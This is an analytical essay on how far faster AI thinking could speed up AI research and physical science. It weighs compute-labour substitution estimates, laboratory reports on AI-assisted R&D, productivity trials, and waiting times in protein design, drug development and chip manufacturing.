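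The most important possible asymmetry is that labour and computing power may each be of limited use without the other, like water and land on a wheat farm. A farmer with a hundredth of the usual water loses most of the crop, but a farmer with a hundred times the usual water gains little. Greenblatt doubts that AI research works this way within the relevant range. The computing power used in research grew more than ten-million-fold between 2012, when the image-recognition program AlexNet appeared, and 2025, and progress continued throughout.

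He also imagines aliens who think 50 times more slowly than humans but have the same computers. For them, becoming as fast as humans would be the great leap. Humans have no particular reason to believe that extra speed stops being useful just above their own level, so he thinks they should expect another speedup of that size to be about as valuable.

This is a good answer to anyone who assumes that human speed is special. It is less convincing against the possibility that gains shrink gradually, with each 50-fold increase in speed bringing less than the one before. The aliens would then gain more from reaching human speed than humans would from the next 50-fold increase, even without a sharp limit.

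One commenter thought SlowCorp would hardly know what to do with its 625,000 chips per researcher, since today's methods suit today's ratio of chips to people. A company that had always had so many chips per researcher would have developed different methods, such as training runs that spread over far more chips and finish in a day. It might do much better than Greenblatt imagines, which would reduce the gain he infers for AutomatedCorp. The commenter offered no other estimate, because nobody knows what research in such a world would look like.

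Another commenter pointed out that ten times as many chips cannot usually make a training run finish ten times sooner. Greenblatt responded by imagining that SlowCorp's chips and networks are also 50 times faster, which keeps the comparison between the companies fair but leaves out a real source of delay. On the table's figures, AutomatedCorp could train a model on 50,000 chips for five years. The real company would have to do the same work on 2.5 million chips in about five calendar weeks, which is possible only if the work can be split efficiently enough across them. If a run takes 30 days, researchers who think 50 times as fast as people wait more than four subjective years for the result.

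### Experiments near the largest scale

One objection seemed to trouble Greenblatt more than the others, and he at first replied that he did not understand it well enough to address it. The objection is that although total computing power grew more than ten-million-fold after AlexNet, the largest models also grew enormously, so the number of experiments a company could run near the largest scale may have stayed about the same. If those experiments limit progress, the history since 2012 doesn't show what happens when researchers become far more plentiful than experiments.

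The commenter supported this by imagining that nobody had ever been allowed to run an experiment larger than AlexNet. Companies could still have bought millions of times more chips, but they would probably have run out of people to plan useful small experiments. Greenblatt was not sure, because people could have used automatic searches to try huge numbers of small variations. The commenter agreed that this would make a difference, but could not think of an equivalent for a company with plenty of thought and few chips.

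Greenblatt also argued that lessons from fairly large experiments should still hold at somewhat larger sizes, so a company would not need to run everything near the maximum. The company could also choose to build smaller models. It might aim for a training run of 10^25 arithmetic operations, giving up a factor of about 1,000 in size. He estimated that this loss was equivalent to a little over four years of progress in algorithms, which the company would make up in two and a half months if smaller experiments let it progress 20 times faster.

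The commenter found that strategy plausible but doubted that researchers can learn everything from small models. Several important recent methods train models to reason at length or to use tools. Experiments on a model as weak as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, might not have shown that any of them worked.

Another commenter cited an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast in which the AI researcher Sholto Douglas described how laboratories choose ideas. Many researchers have long lists of ideas to try, and a change that helps a small model can harm a large one. Teams therefore test promising ideas at several sizes and have to guess whether the trend will continue at larger ones. The commenter, who did not work at a leading laboratory, guessed that companies usually show that a new method works at a scale within a factor of 100 of the final training run.

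Greenblatt answered that a strong version of this view would imply that all past progress is irrelevant to much larger future models. That cannot be quite right, because developers still use many older inventions, including the transformer, the 2017 design behind most language models. The commenter agreed that gains accumulate, but thought each new one required more resources.

Some evidence on past progress favours the objection. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate by Hans Gundlach and others that better training methods reduced the computing needed for a given result by a factor of 1.5 a year for small models and 2.5 a year for the largest. Over five years, these rates compound to reductions of about eightfold and 98-fold. A researcher who tested only small models would have missed most of the improvement.

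Cunningham and colleagues give another possible explanation. Companies were building ever larger models, so they had good reason to look for methods that work at large scale. If the supply of chips had been fixed, they might have looked for methods that help small models and found more of them.

### How far labour can replace computing power

Economists describe the same dispute with a formula for research output. In its simplest form, with both inputs set to 1 at the start and given equal weight, it is:

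output = (½ × labour^*ρ* + ½ × compute^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*)

The exponent *ρ* (rho) measures how well one input can replace the other. At *ρ* = 1 they are interchangeable, and a company could do research with either one alone. At *ρ* = 0 the formula becomes the square root of the product of labour and compute. As *ρ* becomes more negative, the scarcer input increasingly determines the output.

Suppose the amount of compute stays the same and labour rises 50-fold, because the researchers think 50 times faster. If *ρ* is 0, output rises by √50, or about seven times. If *ρ* is −0.5, the calculation has three steps:

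1. Raise 50 to the power −0.5, which gives 0.14.
2. Average this with compute's value of 1, which gives 0.57.
3. Raise 0.57 to the power −2, which gives about 3.1.

With infinite labour, the first step would give 0 and the average would be 0.5, so output could rise at most fourfold. The table also gives the measure economists usually report, the elasticity of substitution *σ* (sigma), which equals 1/(1 − *ρ*).

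| Exponent *ρ* | Elasticity *σ* | Output with 50 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 16 times | No limit |
| 0 | 1 | 7.1 times | No limit |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 4.9 times | 32 times |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 3.1 times | 4 times |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times |

A small difference in *ρ* greatly changes the maximum gain. When *ρ* falls from −0.2 to −0.5, the gain from 50 times the labour falls only from about fivefold to threefold, but the maximum gain falls from 32-fold to fourfold.

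The result also depends on the weight given to each input. If a company divides its budget to get the most research for its money, the share it spends on an input shows how much a little more of that input would help. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training leading models. With a weight of one third for labour and *ρ* at 0, a 50-fold increase in labour raises output only 3.7-fold.

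The formula also makes the slow-corporations comparison nearly symmetric if we use the post's allowance for staff numbers and ignore quality. NormalCorp then has about 154 times as much effective labour as SlowCorp, and AutomatedCorp has about 162 times as much as NormalCorp.

| Exponent *ρ* | NormalCorp's output relative to SlowCorp's | AutomatedCorp's output relative to NormalCorp's |
|---|---|---|
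| 0.5 | 3.4 times | 47 times |
| 0 | 12 times | 13 times |
| −0.5 | 45 times | 3.4 times |

Greenblatt's inference works well if *ρ* is about 0. If *ρ* is −0.5, SlowCorp would be slowed even more than he supposes, but AutomatedCorp would gain little. Even infinitely many researchers could not then produce the guessed 20-fold gain unless compute's weight were below about 22%.

At *ρ* = 0, speed alone produces about a 7.1-fold gain. The extra copies multiply that by only another 1.8, bringing the total to 13-fold, because of the penalty on larger staffs.

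### Two estimates from the same companies

The economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips became much cheaper relative to researchers during that time. If compute can easily replace labour, companies should have greatly increased the number of chips per employee. An elasticity of 2, for example, means that when wages double relative to the price of compute, a company uses four times as much compute per employee.

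The first model measures compute as the raw amount used for research. Its estimated elasticity of substitution between compute and labour is 2.58, which means they are good substitutes. If the two have equal weights, a 50-fold increase in labour would raise output about 19-fold, holding compute fixed.

Their second model, which replaces raw compute with the number of experiments close in size to the largest models, gives an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

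The models give different results because they use different measures of price. A unit of computing became cheaper, and companies bought much more of it per employee, so they appear to have substituted compute for labor. But the largest AI models grew so fast that one full-size experiment became more expensive, even relative to wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments and spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, which suggests that researchers could not do without the experiments.

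Neither result is reliable. If the first model were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation would not change the result, but it changes it a great deal. For the second, Whitfill and Wu had to assume, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that every company used one third as much compute for research as for training every year. This amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed, and they warn that this estimate in particular could be badly wrong.

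Epoch AI later estimated, in a figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute in 2024 for experiments and 10% for final training runs. That is a ratio of nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may classify some runs differently. An error in the ratio would affect the elasticity only if the size of the error changed over time.

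Newer work has not settled the question. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) analyses how far AI labour can replace human labour, but leaves out the possibility that experiments limit what either can achieve. Cunningham and colleagues call the existing evidence on labour and experimental compute inconclusive. They suggest that a laboratory give its teams randomly chosen amounts of each. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

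The elasticity also affects whether research keeps accelerating after the first jump in speed. In Whitfill and Wu's theory, better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, who then find further improvements. If the elasticity is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed, this process eventually stops accelerating unless each advance makes the next one easier by more than its own size, which they consider fairly implausible. If the elasticity is above 1, the process can keep accelerating as long as new ideas don't become harder to find too quickly.

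Studies of past software progress, including one by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research organisation Forethought, find that advances do not make later ones easier by enough to keep progress accelerating. Any lasting acceleration would therefore have to come from AI taking over more of the research.

### What the laboratories report

Google DeepMind reported the clearest negative result in its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon. It found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" and that people remained involved even where AI had automated parts of the work. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) adds that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, but Google attributed this to more compute and organisational investment.

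The finding is striking because AI already wrote more than 75% of the laboratory's production code, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). The share of code changes with about 75% AI involvement rose from roughly 44% in April to 91% in September. But about 88% of changes still needed repeated guidance or contributions from people.

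In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said that recursive self-improvement, by which he meant AI helping to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's growing capabilities. The company had released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

Both statements can be true. If improvements become harder to find, a company needs more and more research effort to keep up a steady pace. AI may now supply much of that effort, in which case progress would have slowed without it. Kavukcuoglu may also have had later work in mind than the report did. More frequent releases do not show that progress has sped up, since each release may be a smaller improvement.

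*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's assessment of Anthropic. METR found capabilities advancing about twice as fast (range 1.3 to 3 times) as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that AI's contribution to research probably caused most of the increase, and it saw no bottlenecks or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. Mowshowitz puts this several months ahead of the timeline in AI 2027.

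METR's figure relies on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many tests into one score. A point at one level may take more work than a point at another, so a score that rises twice as fast doesn't necessarily mean that a year's research was done in six months. Google and Anthropic also used different indexes, so their results may conflict less than they appear to.

Other figures measure how fast researchers work rather than the models' progress. All but the last two rows of the table below are from Cunningham and colleagues.

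| What was measured | Reported gain |
|---|---|
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026, reported by Anthropic | About 8 times |
| Anthropic staff's own estimate of their productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times |
| Technical workers' own estimates in a METR survey, early 2026 | 1.4 to 2 times |
| Pace of capability gains at Anthropic, according to METR | About 2 times |
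| End-to-end AI research at Google DeepMind | No significant gain |

The gains get smaller as the measure moves from code written to progress achieved, although the rows come from different groups and periods. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high. The number of lines is an even weaker guide, since an engineer may write more code because it has become easier to write, not because the project needs it.

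OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) begins to separate these kinds of evidence. It covers inputs such as the use of agents compared with the cost of human labour, how researchers spend their time, and outputs such as code, experiments and OpenAI's own ECI scores. It describes the agents' performance as uneven. Inputs have grown fast, and OpenAI said in July that the share of its research compute used to run coding models had risen 100-fold in six months. That figure reflects how much the company spends on AI labour and doesn't show how much research it gets in return.

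Current measurements also cannot show how well labour replaces compute. If AI did multiply effective labour by four, the formula with equal weights gives a gain of 1.8 times at *ρ* = −0.5, two times at *ρ* = 0 and 2.25 times at *ρ* = 0.5, all within METR's range of 1.3 to 3. With 50 times the labour, the same values of *ρ* give gains of three, seven and 16 times. Seeing no bottlenecks at today's modest speed-up is therefore weak evidence about what would happen at a much larger one.

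### Trials with and without AI

A randomised trial by METR showed that people's estimates of their own speed can be badly wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced programmers who worked on large public software projects they knew well. The programmers supplied 246 real tasks, each of which was randomly assigned to allow or forbid the use of AI.

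Tasks took 19% longer when the programmers could use AI. They had expected it to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

METR started a larger trial with newer tools in August 2025, and described its problems in *We Are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (February 2026). Programmers returning from the first trial took an estimated 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited ones took 4% less. Neither estimate was precise enough to rule out no effect. Both probably understate the time saved, because many programmers refused to take part or held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and AI may have helped most with those tasks. Timing also became unreliable when programmers ran several agents at once.

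These trials are the strongest evidence of cause and effect, but they test tools that newer models have overtaken. They also measure a person working with AI, who still has to write instructions, wait and check the results. A model can write a solution in a minute and leave the programmer with an hour of checking, so a low score doesn't show that the model is slow.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure in tests of AI working alone. Cunningham and colleagues review recent results in which models generally beat people who have eight to 40 hours for a well-defined optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging.

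### Why a faster task need not mean a faster project

The simplest reason is Amdahl's law. If writing code takes up 30% of a research project's calendar time, and training runs, human decisions and reviews take up the rest, then writing code eight times faster shortens the whole project by only about a quarter.

AI also changes which tasks people do. A researcher who can test an idea in an hour instead of a day may test eight ideas instead of one. If she would have tested the best idea first anyway, the other seven will add less, so eight times as many experiments will not produce eight times as much knowledge. One of Greenblatt's commenters thought a tenfold gain was more likely than a twentyfold one, partly because AI copies might keep rediscovering the same insights.

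Some efficiency gains have a limit. Cunningham and colleagues describe software that uses a chip at 50% of its capacity. An AI system can at most double that efficiency, however quickly it works. They also describe a training process with two necessary parts, only one of which AI can improve. If both parts use the same amount of compute and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, the whole process becomes 1.8 times as efficient. Further work on that part can never make the whole process more than twice as efficient. Progress therefore speeds up briefly, then slows until AI can also improve the other part.

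Such spurts are most likely on tasks where the result can be checked automatically with little computation, such as making a model run faster. Progress may be slower on problems such as designing a model that learns efficiently from new experience, because testing a design can require a large training run. A laboratory could therefore improve quickly on its own benchmarks while the abilities that matter elsewhere improve much less.

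Cunningham and colleagues use the available numbers to ask whether AI research has started to accelerate itself, without any growth in staff or chips. In their model, this requires each additional ECI point to make research at least 15% more productive. The threshold comes from two rough estimates:

- A 1% increase in research effort eventually makes algorithms about 1% more efficient.
- A 1% increase in the efficiency of algorithms raises the ECI by about 0.065 points.

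Together, these mean that a 1% increase in research effort adds 0.065 points to the index. The acceleration continues only if that gain raises research effort by at least another 1%, or roughly 15% per point.

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside its first coding agent. Even if productivity had quadrupled over those 16 points, it would have grown only 9% per point. It would have had to grow about ninefold to reach the threshold.

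The calculation averages over more than a year, and its inputs are rough. Cunningham and colleagues believe the gain per point has been rising, so the latest models may be closer to the threshold than the average. They published in September, before METR assessed Anthropic, and METR's finding of a doubled pace fits a rising trend. But a company can progress twice as fast and still be below the threshold if part of the increase depends on buying more chips every year.

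## Observed projects that depend on physical experiments

AI researchers can run their experiments on computers, but biologists, drug companies and chip makers have to work with cells, patients and silicon. In several recent projects, AI reduced weeks or months of analysis and design to a day or two, but the laboratory tests still took weeks and the clinical trials took years.

### A 21-hour search and an unknown function

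In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found a new enzyme system in bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Constantin (2026), in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown*, reports that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input, in 949 sessions, and used 215.6 million tokens. They were told to search a database of 1.9 billion clusters of similar proteins for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

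The agents collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to review. The most interesting find came from a side investigation, when an agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme noticed evenly spaced repeats. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature. The new system, called ART, consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 repeats. CRISPR has a similar array, which stores the guides that direct its enzymes to their targets.

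If the agents wrote all 215.6 million tokens themselves, they produced about nine working years of inner speech. One agent writing 103 tokens a second would have taken 24 days to produce that much, so running many copies at once saved about three weeks. The total may include text the agents read, in which case they did less thinking.

The search suited fast thinkers because the data already existed. Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues explain in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays* that ordinary search programs sort sequences by features chosen in advance and miss oddities outside those features. Human experts notice such oddities but cannot keep up with databases that double every four years. The 21.5 hours do not include the years biologists spent collecting and sequencing the samples.

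Finding out what ART does requires laboratory work by people. Anthropic's scientists found that phages copy the array into a set of distinct short RNAs. Published measurements of one phage show how common they can be: a quarter of an hour after it infected a cell, they accounted for up to 8% of its RNA. But the scientists had not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), last updated on 28 October, still describes ART's function as unknown. That update came 35 days after the announcement, a period about 39 times as long as the search.

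Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN in October that his unpublished work contains "essentially the same finding", though he does not allege deliberate copying. It also quotes Gustavo Sudre of King's College London, who said the gap between an interesting pattern and useful knowledge "is where most of the work lives".

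### Designing proteins and reading instruments

*How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (Anthropic, 2026) describes another Anthropic test, which separates design from laboratory work more clearly. Two Claude models designed binders, small proteins that attach to a chosen target protein. Many medicines work by binding to a target, so this resembles an early step in making a drug. Designing binders has historically taken specialists weeks or months per target. The models had 48 hours to work on many targets at once, or 24 hours for a single one. Two outside firms then made and tested 1,320 designs. Of these, 354 worked, covering 14 of the 15 targets.

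The laboratory tests still take weeks, so the overall gain depends on how long the design used to take:

| Design by people | Laboratory tests | Total before | Total with one day of design | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 56 days | 29 days | 1.9 |
| 12 weeks | 3 weeks | 105 days | 22 days | 4.8 |

These durations are assumptions within the ranges Anthropic gives. In both cases, laboratory tests take up at least 95% of the remaining time, so designing the proteins in an hour instead of a day would hardly help. Part of that day also goes to specialised programs that predict protein shapes, which a faster language model would not speed up. The 48-hour sessions could use up to 12,500 hours of H100 time, equivalent to about 260 chips running throughout.

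Better designs reduce the number of tests needed, but not necessarily the time. In the most successful setup, 35% of designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. If designs succeed independently, a laboratory needs seven of them for a 95% chance of at least one binder, compared with 23 at a success rate of 12.5%. But it can test 23 designs side by side in about the same time as seven, so a higher success rate saves weeks only when it avoids a second round. Success rates also vary greatly by target. For one bacterial protein, the laboratories could not confirm that any of 90 designs worked.

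In the other experiment, Claude analysed a chemical sample from the raw files of two instruments. It worked on both files at once, taking 23 minutes for one and 19 for the other, and its results closely matched those of the contract laboratory that had measured the sample. The laboratory's finished report had arrived four days after the first measurement. Most of that time went on things other than hands-on work, such as waiting for a chemist to become free, so the 250-fold difference between four days and Claude's 23 minutes is weak evidence about speed of thought. According to the laboratory's records, a chemist spends only about two minutes of hands-on work on a spectrum like the one that took Claude 23 minutes.

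Claude also suggested adding heavy water to the sample as a follow-up test to check four of the signals. The laboratory had independently run the same test three days after the first measurement. A machine that suggests the test within half an hour could save most of those three days, but only if a person or a robot is ready to run it.

### A laboratory that runs itself

Robots can remove much of the delay between experiments. In 2020, chemists at the University of Liverpool reported on a mobile robot that searched for better catalysts for making hydrogen from water using light. The robot weighed out ingredients, carried samples between instruments and measured the gas. Software built a statistical model of the results and used it to choose the next mixtures without human input. The software was not a language model and could not change the goal.

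The robot ran 688 experiments in eight days and found mixtures six times as active as the ones it started with. It ran them in 43 batches of 16, averaging about four and a half hours per batch. A person who completed one batch per working day would have needed almost nine weeks.

Running tests in parallel saved a lot of time. At four and a half hours each, the 688 experiments would have taken over four months if run one at a time. But the software used earlier results to choose new mixtures, so it could not run all 43 batches at once.

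Faster thinking would have saved almost no time here, because the software chose each batch very quickly. Better choices could have saved more, since a more capable system that reached the same result in half as many batches would have finished the search in four days. Faster instruments would also have shortened each batch, at least until the chemical reaction became the slowest step.

### From a target to an approved drug

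Drug developers first choose a target in the body and make a compound that acts on it. They test the compound's safety in animals, then run three phases of trials in people. In phase I, they mainly test safety in a small group. In phase II, they look for early signs that the drug works, and in phase III they usually compare it with a placebo or an existing treatment in a much larger group. A regulator then reviews the results.

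*Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* reports that trial phases for successful drugs between 2011 and 2020 lasted from 2.3 years for phase I to 3.6 years for phase II. The length of the earlier stages is harder to determine. *Sustainable rare diseases business and drug access*, from 2013, puts the average time from discovery to registration at 12 to 13 years, including 5.7 years of trials. Subtracting the trials and 1.3 years of review leaves about five and a half years for discovery and animal tests. The animal tests take about one of those years, according to a common industry estimate.

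Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that gradually scars the lungs, shows where AI has made a difference. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and to design the compound. The table compares rentosertib's approximate schedule with the typical one.

| Stage | Typical duration | Rentosertib |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery | 4.5 years | 1.5 years |
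| Animal and other safety tests | 1 year | 1 year |
| Phase I | 2.3 years | 1.3 years |
| Phase II, up to the start of phase III | 3.6 years | 3.2 years |
| Phase III | 3.3 years | Under way |
| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | Not yet begun |
| Total | 16 years | 7 years so far |

Insilico Medicine announced the last phase of trials for rentosertib in July (*Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib*, 2026) and reported the first dose two months later (Insilico Medicine, 2026). If phase III and the review take the typical 4.6 years, approval will come in 2031, about 12 years after the project began. That would be around four years sooner than is typical, with three of those years saved in discovery. The shorter phase I may have little to do with AI. The drug could still fail, and the typical durations describe only drugs that succeeded.

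If discovery took no time, the typical path would still last 11.5 years, so the whole process would be only 1.4 times as fast. *Trends in clinical development timeframes for antiviral drugs launched in the UK* notes that the three trial phases may take more than half the time from discovery to approval.

How long a trial must last depends partly on the disease. Pulmonary fibrosis usually reduces breathing capacity over months or years, so large trials commonly follow each patient for about a year. Trials for some cancers can produce results sooner, because scans can show within weeks or months whether a tumour has shrunk. In *Clinical development and marketing application review times for novel orphan-designated drugs*, the median drug for a rare disease took 7.2 years from its first trial to the application for approval, but the lung cancer drug adagrasib took 2.9 years. Adagrasib went through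 accelerated approval, in which regulators accept an early sign of benefit before they have proof that patients live longer.

Detecting a drug's side effects involves two kinds of delay. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial needs about 3,000 patients for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. Recruiting at more hospitals can fill the trial sooner. But if the harm appears only after two years of treatment, enrolling more patients will not reveal it within one year, unless researchers can find an earlier warning sign.

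If discovery took no time and every drug moved through trials as quickly as adagrasib, developing a drug would take about 5.2 years, including animal tests and review. That is a third of the typical time. Much of the time in past trials was therefore not strictly necessary, though most diseases don't allow drugs to be tested that quickly.

### Waiting for the next chip

A mind that gets faster by moving to better hardware has to wait until somebody makes that hardware. Designing a leading chip takes roughly two years, often longer. A factory then takes about three months to build the circuits layer by layer on a silicon wafer, in many hundreds of steps. Packaging the chips, testing them and installing them in a data centre can add another three months. If the tests reveal a serious fault, the designers may need a second manufacturing run.

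A new chip factory takes years to build and bring into production. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's leading chips, began building its first factory in Arizona in 2021 and reached volume production in late 2024. Some new chips don't need a new factory, though. NVIDIA's H100 and the Blackwell chips that followed it use the same family of manufacturing processes.

The 1996 recursive Moore's law argument left out such waits. In the table below, each two-year doubling cycle includes a fixed wait, and only the rest of the cycle gets shorter as the designers speed up. The last row adds building a new factory to every cycle.

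| Fixed wait in each doubling | Calendar time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|
| None, as in the 1996 argument | 4 years |
| 6 months, for one run of wafers | 13 years |
| 10 months, for two runs | 19 years |
| 3.5 years, for a new factory each time | 74 years |

Human engineers who take two years per doubling would need 40 years. Fast designers who wait six months each time would finish in about a third of that time, but they could never exceed two doublings a year. The last row applies only if each factory depends on lessons from the one before. It is too pessimistic if companies can build several factories at once or reuse old ones.

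The two-year doubling is too fast for a language model's serial speed. At the rate Erdil found for NVIDIA chips, that speed doubles in about three chip generations, or six years if a new generation arrives every two years.

### Rough waiting shares

For each project, the table gives estimates of the share of time that people working without AI would spend waiting and the largest speedup possible from faster thinking.

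| Project | Waiting share | Largest speedup | Basis of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding ART and its function | At least 30% | 3.5 times | Assumes three months of expert analysis; the laboratory work had lasted at least 35 days and was unfinished |
| Designing and testing a binder | 20% to 50% | 2 to 5 times | Assumed durations within Anthropic's ranges |
| Liverpool's robot search | Nearly 100% | About 1 | Recorded running time; software had already replaced the human planner |
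| Developing a drug | 33% to 72% | 1.4 to 3 times | Average durations, and the same path with adagrasib's trial time |
| Designing and making a chip | 25% to 36% | 3 to 4 times | Typical industry schedules with one or two runs of wafers |
| Building a chip factory | Over 80% | Less than 1.3 times | A guess, since most of the time goes on construction and installing machines |

These estimates are rough, and the one for ART could rise above 90% if its function takes years to establish. The estimates for drugs could be too low, because discovery also involves making and testing compounds, or too high, because a good early measure of whether a treatment works could bring the waiting share below a third. Most of the other figures describe work as people organise it now, so a fast thinker who found ways to avoid the slow tests could wait less. But even the lowest estimate in the table is 40 times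 the 0.5% waiting share that would let a five-year project finish in ten days.
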